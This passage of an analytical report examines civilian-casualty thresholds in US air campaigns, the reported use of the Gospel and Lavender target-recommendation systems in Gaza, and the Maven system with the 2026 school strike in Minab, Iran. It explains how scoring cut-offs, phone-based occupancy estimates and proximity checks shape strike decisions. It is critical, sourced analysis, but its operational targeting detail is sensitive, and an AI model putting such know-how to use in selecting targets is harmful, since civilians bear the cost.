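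Limits also varied with the target's importance. Gersten said a strike on Osama bin Laden would have had a limit of 30, while the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Setting limits this way is a rough form of weighing, done in advance for a class of targets, so it cannot account for what killing a particular commander on a particular night would achieve.

Even when the threshold was zero, commanders could seek approval for strikes that were likely to kill civilians. In 2015 and 2016, Gersten was a deputy commander of the coalition fighting the Islamic State. When he thought a strike would exceed the limit, he called his superior, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who eventually told him to call Central Command directly. Gersten then woke General Lloyd Austin, who headed the command, to ask for authority to go up to 15. Gersten said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told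 him to do what he thought best.

Gersten takes this as a sign that his superiors trusted his judgment of proportionality. In that case, the decision went up to Austin, who sent it straight back. A higher commander's approval is supposed to add a second judgment, but nothing in this account suggests that it did.

The figure is obviously rounded, and Gersten presumably called only about strikes he could defend. Austin may have agreed so readily because officers had already dropped their weaker proposals. To an outsider, this would look much the same as Austin approving every request regardless of merit. A count of the strikes that officers abandoned instead of calling would help distinguish the two.

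In 2016, the coalition also let lower-level commanders decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable. Central Command's commander had previously made this decision, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the task force commander or his deputy could now make it. Common Dreams (2016), in an opinion piece that draws on USA Today, put MacFarland's new limit at 10 expected civilian deaths. In December his successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, gained the power to delegate some approvals further. Townsend's spokesman said the change did not reflect a lower tolerance for civilian casualties, according to The Cipher Brief.

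Such changes require no new law or estimation method. Changing a few cells in a matrix can alter how much scrutiny thousands of strikes receive. A US review of data from 2015 to 2017, which The Cipher Brief summarises, concluded that delegation was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties. The government was reviewing its own decision, but the finding is plausible, because a junior general with good information may judge a strike better than a senior one woken at night.

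### What the number leaves undecided

The threshold's basic function is to determine who must approve a strike. Crowder said of the casualty estimate in 2007, "That will determine who the approval authority is." A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News the same and added that the threshold does not determine whether forces may attack.

People who worked with the threshold sometimes treated it as a rule about what was allowed rather than a rule about who decides. In the same article, a US intelligence official recalls asking soldiers in a special operations drone programme how they decided when too many civilians were present. One replied that if the number was under 10, "we're good to take the shot".

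The official wording made this mistake easier to make. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the threshold the "primary decision aid" and wrote that the estimate helps a commander determine whether the rules of engagement permit the attack and who may approve it. The Joint Staff had been clearer in its 2009 briefing, which described the estimate as a way to identify how sensitive a strike is and left the proportionality analysis to the commander.

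A casualty threshold can also cap the risk to civilians, but only if nobody may exceed it or if the officials who can approve strikes above it sometimes refuse. NATO had such a cap for planned strikes in Afghanistan in 2007, when a spokesman said that forces would not attack a compound if they had reasonable evidence that a single civilian was inside. From 2013, the US required near certainty that counterterrorism strikes would not kill or injure civilians, which had a similar effect. Both caps were stricter than the law of war. Under the US policy, several agencies reviewed proposed strikes and the President made the final decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released*.

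The casualty estimate covers only one side of the proportionality comparison, the expected harm to civilians. Geoffrey Corn, a legal scholar and former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that no table in law or doctrine makes a tank worth two civilian casualties or a command post worth five. The threshold cannot serve as such a table, because it stays the same whether the strike would end a siege or destroy a broken lorry.

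A strike can therefore be unlawful even when its casualty estimate is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the estimate for the warehouse is 8. Overnight, the mechanics move out with their tools and leave two wrecked vehicles behind. With an estimate of 8, the strike would need no higher approval. The wrecks may still be military objects, but destroying them would gain almost nothing, and 8 civilian casualties would be excessive on nearly any view.

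The strike could also be unlawful while the shop was still busy. If the neighbours leave for work every morning and waiting a few hours would reduce the casualty estimate to zero, an attacker with no reason to hurry must wait. The duty to take precautions requires this regardless of the threshold.

A strike can be lawful even if its casualty estimate exceeds the threshold. Suppose that fighters in a house are about to fire rockets into a crowded town, that only bombing the house can stop them in time, and that the estimate is 14. A reasonable commander could accept that harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says that an attacker may be nearly certain that civilians will die and still attack lawfully. A commander who bombed the house without asking for approval would disobey the rules of engagement but would not necessarily violate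 the law of war.

The casualty threshold and the proportionality rule both apply to expected casualties, so the outcome of a strike does not settle whether it complied with either. In March 2015, when the threshold was zero, a US strike on an Islamic State checkpoint near Hatra, Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child. BuzzFeed News describes this as a violation of the threshold, but that depends on whether the people involved should have expected those deaths.

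The US investigator of the 2017 Mosul bombing wrote that the commander in Erbil would not have approved it had he known about the civilians in the house, because his "proportionality assessment would have been drastically different". The commander evidently saw this assessment as his own task, although he lacked the most important fact.

### Restraint, or a substitute for judgment?

Sarah Holewinski, who advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later directed Human Rights Watch's Washington office, defends the threshold as a "forcing mechanism". She argues that it makes officials discuss, before they enter a conflict, how many civilian casualties they will accept. Gersten's phone calls are weak evidence against her argument because they came long after that stage, but they suggest that the threshold forced little discussion about individual strikes.

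Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars thinks that commanders who fight from the air are cut off from the people below and need a check on their decisions. He says there is strong evidence that lower thresholds mean less harm to civilians. The connection is plausible, but campaigns are hard to compare because governments choose low thresholds when they already want to be cautious, and they tend to relax the rules when a battle reaches a large city, where more civilians would die anyway.

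The planners' behavior supports Woods better. In 2003 they reworked hundreds of attacks to bring the casualty estimate under 30, and at Hawija they dropped the first plan because its estimate was above zero. On this evidence, the threshold restrained planners more than the people who approved strikes. Hawija also shows the weakness of this restraint, since planners reduced only the harm that the method counted.

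Gersten objects that a number cannot allow for the confusion and speed of war. He thinks the decision should stay with commanders, who train for their whole careers to make such decisions and answer for them. This objection fits his experience of the calls to Austin, but it fits less well with his account of the threshold's origin. In that account, commanders wanted a number so that lawyers could no longer stop them, which means the number replaced the lawyer's judgment at least as much as the commander's.

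Deptula argues that the zero threshold goes far beyond what the law requires and backfires, because a slower campaign gives a group like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The former military lawyer objected that fighters adapt, telling BuzzFeed News that once a president announces that US forces will not strike near civilians, an enemy will never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back.

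Both objections are serious, but they apply mainly to a limit of zero that the enemy knows about, and much less to a secret limit of 5 or 10. If Austin always granted exceptions, a zero threshold cannot have blocked many strikes that officers were prepared to request. It would have delayed those strikes and prevented others that nobody thought worth a call.

### Removal in 2018

The Pentagon removed the threshold from its method in 2018, in the classified version C of the instruction. Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon described the removal as one of the lessons of the war against the Islamic State but gave the newspaper no supporting figures.

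The officers' experience suggests two likely reasons. If superiors waived the limit whenever someone asked, it added delay and changed few decisions. Garlasco added that a limit serves little purpose if the military never checks its estimates against actual deaths. His objection is sound, but it also applies to what came next, because a commander who weighs expected harm without a threshold still relies on the same unchecked estimate.

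Without the threshold, US forces still had to refer a strike to a higher authority if the expected harm exceeded the regional command's criteria. The rule does not prevent a command from writing a number into its criteria, and outsiders could not easily find out if one did, because these orders are usually secret.

In 2021, Pentagon officials were considering a new policy on civilian harm, and Defense Daily reported that it was unclear whether they would bring back the threshold or adopt a measure without numbers. Garlasco said a broader approach had already replaced the threshold, one that included training, planning, tracking and investigating casualties, and making amends. The strategy the Pentagon launched in 2022 moved toward this approach. Margulies also prefers a system built on good practice, with numbers as one indicator of how well it works.

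Such a programme can correct problems that a threshold does not address, such as poor video or analysts who do not share information, but it does not give a night-shift officer a fixed point at which to stop and call someone.

The Pentagon has not announced a return of the threshold, and in 2025 the Trump administration ended most of the programme meant to replace it. US forces now have no such limit unless the unpublished 2024 version of the instruction or a command's secret orders contain one.

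## Israeli target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The Israeli military raised its casualty threshold five years after the Pentagon dropped its own. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Israeli commanders gave mid-ranking officers the power to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Officers now had to find tens of thousands of targets and relied on software to do it.

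Two of the programs became widely known: the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by early December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military credited the Gospel with finding fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Abraham's *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (2023) lists the Gospel among the apparent causes of the destruction, along with wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian deaths.

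### Where the claims come from

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine produced with the Hebrew news site Local Call. In it, six intelligence officers who had served in the war describe the system anonymously. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six people, so it does not independently confirm their accounts.

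*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times article, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most were anonymous, but the reporters had the orders themselves and checked them with officers who knew their content.

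The Israeli military says that an analyst must identify every target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026). It describes the Gospel as a tool that only suggests objects to look into, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It calls the claim that these tools select targets autonomously "completely false."

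| Claim | Basis | The Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel recommends buildings to analysts | Official statements | Confirms this; analysts must examine each suggestion |
| Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 | Anonymous officers; a recorded lecture describes a similar ranking | Denies using AI to predict who is a militant |
| The list reached 37,000 names | Four anonymous officers | Denies that a kill list exists |
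| About 90 percent of the names in a sample were right | Anonymous officers | Gives no figure |
| Officers checked only the target's sex, in about 20 seconds | Anonymous officers | Says analysts verify every target independently |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians per strike | A military order, and anonymous officers | Acknowledges that the rules changed |
| Phone signals determined how many people officers assumed were in a house | 17 anonymous soldiers and officials | Did not answer questions about it |

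### Learning what a fighter looks like

According to the officers, Lavender starts from data about people whom the military already regards as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learns which features these people share. It then looks for them in data that Israel has collected on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and scores almost everyone on how likely they are to be a militant.

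The features Lavender uses are not publicly known. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender, lists features a system of this kind could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often. The commander wrote under initials, but five people in the unit told +972 Magazine who he was. He describes human staff as a "bottleneck" that keeps an army from producing enough targets.

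Before Lavender could compute anything, people had to judge whose data would count as a fighter's. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Under the military's own rules, only members of an armed group and people who take a direct part in the fighting are lawful targets, so a rescue worker's job alone would not make them one.

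A wrong label of this kind does more damage than a wrong entry in a target folder. When an American analyst chooses the wrong function code for a building, the error affects that building, but if trainers label rescue workers as fighters, the program raises the score of every civilian who uses a phone the way rescue workers do. An officer reviewing one of those civilians months later would see the high score but not the labelling decision behind it.

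### A cut-off that moved

Somebody also had to choose the score above which a person became a candidate for attack. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an officer identified as "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's centre for data science and AI, described this step for a system the military had used in Gaza in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage that +972 Magazine obtained. He stressed that people make the final decisions.

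This lecture is the best evidence on scoring, since an officer gave it before the war and had no reason to discredit the military. It is hard to reconcile with the reply to the Guardian in which the military denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Both could be true if the military had stopped using the system by then, or if it does not consider a ranking by similarity to be a prediction.

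The senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the cut-off depended on demand. On days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at staff to bring more. At times the definition of an operative became so broad that the program listed police officers and civil defence staff.

If the cut-off fell from 80 on Monday to 70 on Tuesday because of a shortage of targets, a man with a score of 75 would be treated as a civilian on Monday and as a candidate for attack on Tuesday, although nobody had learned anything new about whether he belonged to Hamas.

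Lowering a cut-off can still be reasonable if analysts investigate every name, because the extra false leads then take up their time but need not lead to attacks on the wrong people. How much harm changing the cut-off did therefore depends on the check that followed.

### What 10 percent means for 37,000 names

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that about 90 percent of the people were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list, according to the sources. If that rate held when the list was longest, the number of people wrongly on it was:

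37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The number of names on the list is not a death toll, and nobody has published how many of those people the air force attacked. The officers also disagree about how long the bombing of junior suspects lasted. E. said it took place only in the first week or two, which would mean that much of it came before the list was approved. A. described permissive rules for most of his service.

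The figure of 3,700 errors is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The choice of cut-off matters more, because the error rate may be higher among people with lower scores. If the 20,000 people with the highest scores included 1,000 errors, or 5 percent, the other 17,000 would have to include 2,700, or about 16 percent, for the total to be 3,700. An officer who relied on the 90 percent figure while working through the lower end of the list would then underestimate the risk. A cut-off lower than the one in the sample would add people about whom the sample provided no information.

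The accuracy figure also depends on what "affiliated" means. The Guardian reports that US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. A list of 37,000 that was 90 percent correct would contain 33,300 real fighters, more than that entire wing. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but the program would still have had to identify nearly every fighter. It seems more likely that looser links to Hamas counted as correct in the sample, or that the error rate was higher when the list was longest.

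One of the officers defended accepting the errors, arguing that nobody in a war has time to investigate every junior fighter. B. trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since people also misidentify targets, as the American strikes in Kunduz and Kabul showed. But the army knew about the 10 percent error rate only because people had checked several hundred names by hand and recognised the mistakes, so human review could have caught many of the errors.

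### Twenty seconds

For junior suspects, the sources said, the only required check was whether the target was a man. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's name or voice meant that the program had made a mistake. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

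The human reviewer's check could not distinguish a male civilian from a male fighter. It could catch the error if a fighter's wife was now using his phone, but not if his son or brother was, a mix-up that B. said happened often. A male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a fighter would also have passed.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour per name, 200 analysts dividing the list would each need 185 hours, or about 23 shifts. Kingsley describes hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets, though they had other work too. A thorough review of the list would have been slow and labor-intensive, but possible.

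The Israeli military says that its rules forbid what B. describes. Kingsley's evidence suggests that both accounts may have some basis in fact. At least eight officers said that verification varied between units. Some units accepted a person as a militant only after a soldier had heard him talk about his role in the armed wing. In others, according to three officers, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

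So the army probably had both written rules that required an independent examination and units that skipped it. The remaining dispute is about responsibility. B. and his colleagues say the army authorized the shortcut, while the military's account implies that anyone who took it was breaking the rules.

After officers accepted a name, other programs helped find the person. One of them, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a target entered his family home. A source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision that no senior officer had made.

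### Civilian limits by rank

The Israeli rules have four levels. Level Zero forbids putting any civilians at risk, and the others allow up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths. Kingsley reports these changes:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often no expected civilian deaths; sometimes up to 5; rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians per strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
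| 8 October | Strikes may endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total; commanders dropped this cap two days later |
| 5 November | Special permission needed above 10 for low-ranking fighters who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed above 10 for almost everyone except the most senior commanders |

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine recalled similar limits of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks "really difficult", and then rose again. Four officers told Kingsley that generals, and sometimes politicians, approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. In the campaign against the Islamic State, a US deputy commander had to call his superior for permission to risk killing 15 civilians.

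The daily cap of 500 addressed the problem that small risks add up over many strikes, as they did when the coalition carried out 81 attacks in Mosul in one day. But Michael Schmitt, one of the two lawyers who proposed a balance for uncertain targets, told the Times that officers might treat the cap as a quota to fill.

Two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, show how the new limits affected one family. In 2014, the air force phoned his neighbours twice and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone got out unharmed. On 10 October 2023, after commanders had made such warnings optional, a one-ton bomb killed him and 20 relatives, including a two-month-old baby, according to his brother.

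Like the American thresholds, the limit fixed part of the proportionality judgment in advance. The same limit of 20 civilians applied whether the target was an armed fighter or a money changer. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some strikes and clearly not in others.

The military agrees with Harrison on the law. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that it assesses the military advantage and the expected harm individually for each target. This conflicts with the testimony of A., who worked in a target operations room and said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The order of 7 October does not disprove the IDF's claim, because an officer with authority to risk 20 civilians can still refuse a strike that would kill 8.

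Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI tools may reduce proportionality to a calculation, and sees them as the next step in a longer trend that includes the US threshold. The timing in Gaza supports the claim about a longer trend more than the warning about AI. Commanders issued the limit of 20 on the first afternoon of the war, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's list, and officers did not need software to apply it. The software supplied thousands more people to whom they could apply the limit.

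### Counting people by their phones

To apply a limit, officers needed a count of the people in the house. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time finding out who was inside. In this one, Kingsley reports, they routinely relied on a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks, and compared current phone and Wi-Fi activity in each with the level before the war. It took the result as the share of residents who had stayed, so the estimate for a house was:

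people in the house = residents before the war × share of residents still in the sector

If half of a neighbourhood seemed to have left, a house with 10 residents was counted as having 5. A source told +972 Magazine that the calculation sometimes produced fractions. According to the NZ Herald, two people described software that also analysed drone footage, so some estimates may have used more than phone data.

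On 16 November 2023, Israeli forces struck a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. By then the neighbourhood was largely empty. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had stayed, the model would have estimated that 3 people were in the house (16 × 0.2 = 3.2). According to two surviving brothers, 52 people were sheltering there, and at least 42 died.

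An estimate of 3 deaths is within even the limit of 5, so a strict limit or a conscientious commander might not have prevented the strike. A commander who weighed 3 expected deaths against the value of a tunnel would have been exercising judgment based on an estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 16.

Phones are a poor guide to who is at home. Power and network failures take them offline, so the model cannot distinguish a neighbourhood without electricity from one without people. Phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours before the Malaka strike. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* adds that small children and many old people carry no phone.

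People also crowd together in war, so the model's estimate can be accurate for a neighbourhood but wrong for every house in it. For example, if 200 people remain in a neighbourhood of 100 houses that each had 10 residents, the model assigns 2 people to each house. If those 200 have gathered in 10 houses for safety, those houses hold 20 people each and the other 90 are empty.

Attacks on people at home make this error worse. Officers chose which houses to bomb using phone signals or alerts that indicated somebody was inside, and if one member of a family is still in a house, the rest are more likely to be there too. Applying the neighbourhood average to such a house ignores this evidence.

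The estimate could also be out of date by the time of the strike. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. A source told +972 Magazine that the air force once bombed a house at 3 a.m. because the target had been there at 8 p.m. The target had since left with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

Starting in November 2023, senior US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli Air Force analysts also urged colleagues to check for civilians with drones, but little happened for at least several weeks. The method was still in use in May 2025, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025), which relies on two anonymous intelligence sources. Evacuation tables marked areas green if no more than 20 percent of residents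 remained. One source said the whole area he dealt with in Khan Younis was green but "clearly wasn't" empty.

Just Security suggests that Israel might defend the method by arguing that nothing better may have been feasible in the first days of the war, and that a rough estimate is better than none. This defense is fair for that stage but much weaker after months of war in a small territory that Israeli drones watch around the clock. Israel had also faced the objection before, after it killed the Hamas leader Salah Sehade and 14 bystanders in 2002. An official commission concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put proper resources into examining the expected harm.

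### Precautions before an officer sees a name

The Israeli military's main defence of these systems is that a trained person stands between the software and the strike. Much of the criticism also focuses on that person, who critics say had too little time or trusted the program too much. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the legal duty to verify targets begins much earlier than that person's review. He illustrates this with the reported workings of Lavender, without assuming that the reports are accurate.

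Wolf reasons that the duty to verify exists to make mistaken attacks on civilians less likely, so it must cover every stage at which people can make them more or less likely. He distinguishes these decisions:

- which classes of people the law allows forces to attack
- what method staff will use to sort individuals into those classes
- which features will count as signs of membership
- whether a particular person belongs to the class
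- whether the person at a particular place is really that individual

A soldier who meets an armed man in uniform only has to classify him. A system like Lavender classifies a person from data, and officers must find him later, so both steps can fail. The reported sample was used to check whether names belonged on the list. Nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that it was also used to check whether the person still had the phone or was still in the house. If the phone and house information were each also right 90 percent of the time, an invented figure, only about 73 percent of attacks would find the right kind of person in the right place (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73).

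The duty covers only feasible precautions, so armies may take military disadvantages into account. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its expected benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as slower operations. He accepts that a higher standard of accuracy will make the system miss some real fighters, and he treats this as a legitimate consideration too.

On this reasoning, several of the reported choices look hard to defend even if time was short. Removing civil defence workers from the training data would have taken a data team a few hours and might have lost a few targets whom the army could not lawfully attack anyway. Fixing the cut-off so that nobody could lower it on a slow day would have reduced the number of targets, but mostly by excluding the least certain ones. Retesting the list after each change of the cut-off would have taken staff time, though the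 army had already found enough people to test several hundred names once. Requiring an hour of manual verification for each target would have been a much greater burden, and is more open to dispute under Wolf's test.

The argument's weak point is that the military does the weighing itself, in secret and during a war. A commander who believes the country's existence is at stake, as a senior Israeli officer told the Times the leadership did, can judge almost any delay unacceptable. But the program can be designed before an emergency. Engineers built and tested Lavender's predecessors before October 2023, so they could have made many of these choices, and lawyers could have reviewed them, while no one under fire was waiting for the result.

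### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. But the software keeps records that could help settle the question, because each account implies different ones.

If analysts examined each target independently, the logs should show that they opened intercepted calls and other raw intelligence for each name and rejected a good share of the names. With an error rate of 10 percent, a reviewer who approved 500 names in a row would almost certainly have missed many errors. If B. is right, the logs would show approvals seconds apart and hardly any rejections of men. If practice varied, as Kingsley found, the logs should differ greatly between units.

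The records of the sample would show who drew it, what counted as affiliation and what the cut-off was. The instructions the intelligence directorate issued in October 2023 also matter, because the military's statement describes "regulations in force" and was updated three years later. Written approval to rely on the list would vindicate the six officers. Orders forbidding units to rely on it, or records of officers refusing strikes even though the estimate was within the limit, would support the military.

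Overall casualty figures are of limited use in assessing target-recommendation systems. According to the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t*, researchers often count women, children and old people as civilians and infer how many of the men were civilians, so their ratios depend on disputable assumptions. Even an undisputed ratio would not show whether civilian deaths resulted from a flawed target list, a high limit on permitted civilian deaths, or a wrong estimate of who was at home.

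Comparing estimated with actual deaths for individual strikes would separate these causes, but the records may not exist. The sources told +972 Magazine that the army stopped its routine post-strike checks for junior suspects and often did not know whether the target had died. Eleven officers told Kingsley that reviews rarely tried to count dead civilians. In late 2024 a panel under the chief of staff was examining hundreds of strikes. For many of the other strikes, investigators would have to start with the rubble, survivors' lists of names and any estimate the strike cell had saved.

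## AI-supported targeting and the school strike in Minab, 2026

The Maven Smart System is the nearest American counterpart to the Israeli systems. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. US forces used the system in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

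### From detection to approval

Maven's oldest function is detection. Programs trained on large amounts of drone video mark objects in live feeds. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

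Correctly detecting an object does not establish that it is a lawful target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the night in 2019 when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most surveillance was aimed at the compound, and the Maven program marked a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat. He says they were driving home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Although Maven had correctly found a vehicle, the commander still had to decide during the raid whether it was a threat, with little information about who was inside.

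Targeting a fixed site such as a naval base starts from an existing target record. Maven displays satellite images, radar data and other intelligence together, and language models scan and summarise related documents. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude does this kind of work. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that Maven now also includes the language model Grok. The software makes a record quicker to find and read, but not more accurate. If an analyst coded a building as a naval facility ten years ago, a summary of the record will normally still describe it as one.

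Maven can also suggest targets, help staff rank them and propose how to strike each one, including the fuel and munitions. Staff build the plan by clicking and dragging within a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The officer who receives the ranking sees a computed result, but somebody had to decide what makes a target important. In a long list, the order also affects which targets people study closely.

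A person still approves the strike, and Albergotti reports no sign that the military or Palantir wants to remove people from the process altogether. But Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### The collateral concern check

Before approval, software can also check whether anything protected is near the target. Palantir calls its version the collateral concern check, and engineers demonstrated the idea in Washington in 2025. The program draws a circle around the proposed target and searches selected data sets for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians might be.

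According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the user decides how wide the circle is, which data sets to search and how many times to run the check during the targeting process. The tool always searches the global no-strike list, and commanders can require other data sets. Arnav Jagasia, a Palantir engineer, calls the tool "data agnostic" because it runs against whatever data the customer wants.

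The search is purely computational, so human judgment enters only through the settings, such as the radius. Suppose a town has ten protected places per square kilometre. A circle with a radius of 150 metres covers about 0.07 square kilometres and contains 0.7 of them on average. Doubling the radius quadruples the area and raises the average to 2.8. Staff using the smaller circle may miss a clinic that the strike could damage, but the larger one raises an alert on nearly every check in the town, and people who see alerts all day get used to dismissing them.

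The choice of data sets matters even more, because the search cannot find a school that is missing from all of them. Palantir's staff acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date. They suggest adding phone locations, recent photos and videos from social media, and reports from aid organisations. AI can search this material for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects each one. Phone data misled Israeli officers about who was at home in Gaza, but here it would supplement other sources. A false sign of civilians would also usually cause an unnecessary delay at worst.

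A clean result means only that the chosen lists have no entry within the chosen distance. An officer in a hurry can easily take it to mean that no civilians are there.

### A thousand targets on the first day

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalls that in 2015 planners fighting the Islamic State told him that approving a target could take more than 45 days. The Iran war moved much faster, and according to The Decoder, Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. An Airwars analysis found that more sites were hit in the opening days than at the start of other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza.

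Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg has since moved to make Maven a program of record, with an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. He also required all the armed services to adopt it by September 2026. Officials reportedly argued that targeting in Iran was an improvement overall, even counting Minab. Testing that claim would require comparing the expected and actual harm from each strike, but in 2021 the Pentagon dismissed the need for such statistics.

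### The morning of 28 February

The school was called Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree"). Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) describes it as one of more than 30 schools of that name for families tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the Guard base next door, and others were local children, many from the Baluch minority. The building had once been part of the base.

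Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, the teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools were closing across the country. One father fetched his son and offered two young relatives a lift, but left without them because their own father was on his way. About ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions.

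The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A teacher in the schoolyard remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars's casualty record (2026). Airwars counts at least two missiles at the school and the pharmacy beside it. Iran's education ministry said there were three, and the Associated Press could not establish the number. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there.

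The death tolls also differ, partly because reporters understood one Iranian figure in two ways. The Associated Press gives 168 as the total that state media reported. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 168 as the number of children killed, plus 14 adults. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) cites another figure, from Iran's ambassador to the United Nations.

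| Deaths | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 pupils | The county prosecutor, in April | Airwars |
| 157 to 168, including at least 123 children | Airwars, from names and other reports | Associated Press |
| 168 | Iranian state media | Associated Press |
| At least 175 | Iran's ambassador to the UN | The Independent |
| 182, including 168 children | Iranian state media | Cohen |

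The lowest death tolls are probably the most accurate, because the people who compiled them worked from names. The prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156, including an unborn child, after an investigation that used DNA tests. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the 156 victims.

The evidence of US responsibility for the school strike is strong. The military has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guard base. CNN's sources said that the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. President Trump blamed Iran in March and still did not think the United States was responsible in late June, but in July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible. By mid-October the government had not formally admitted that the United States hit the school.

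### An old label and a set of warnings

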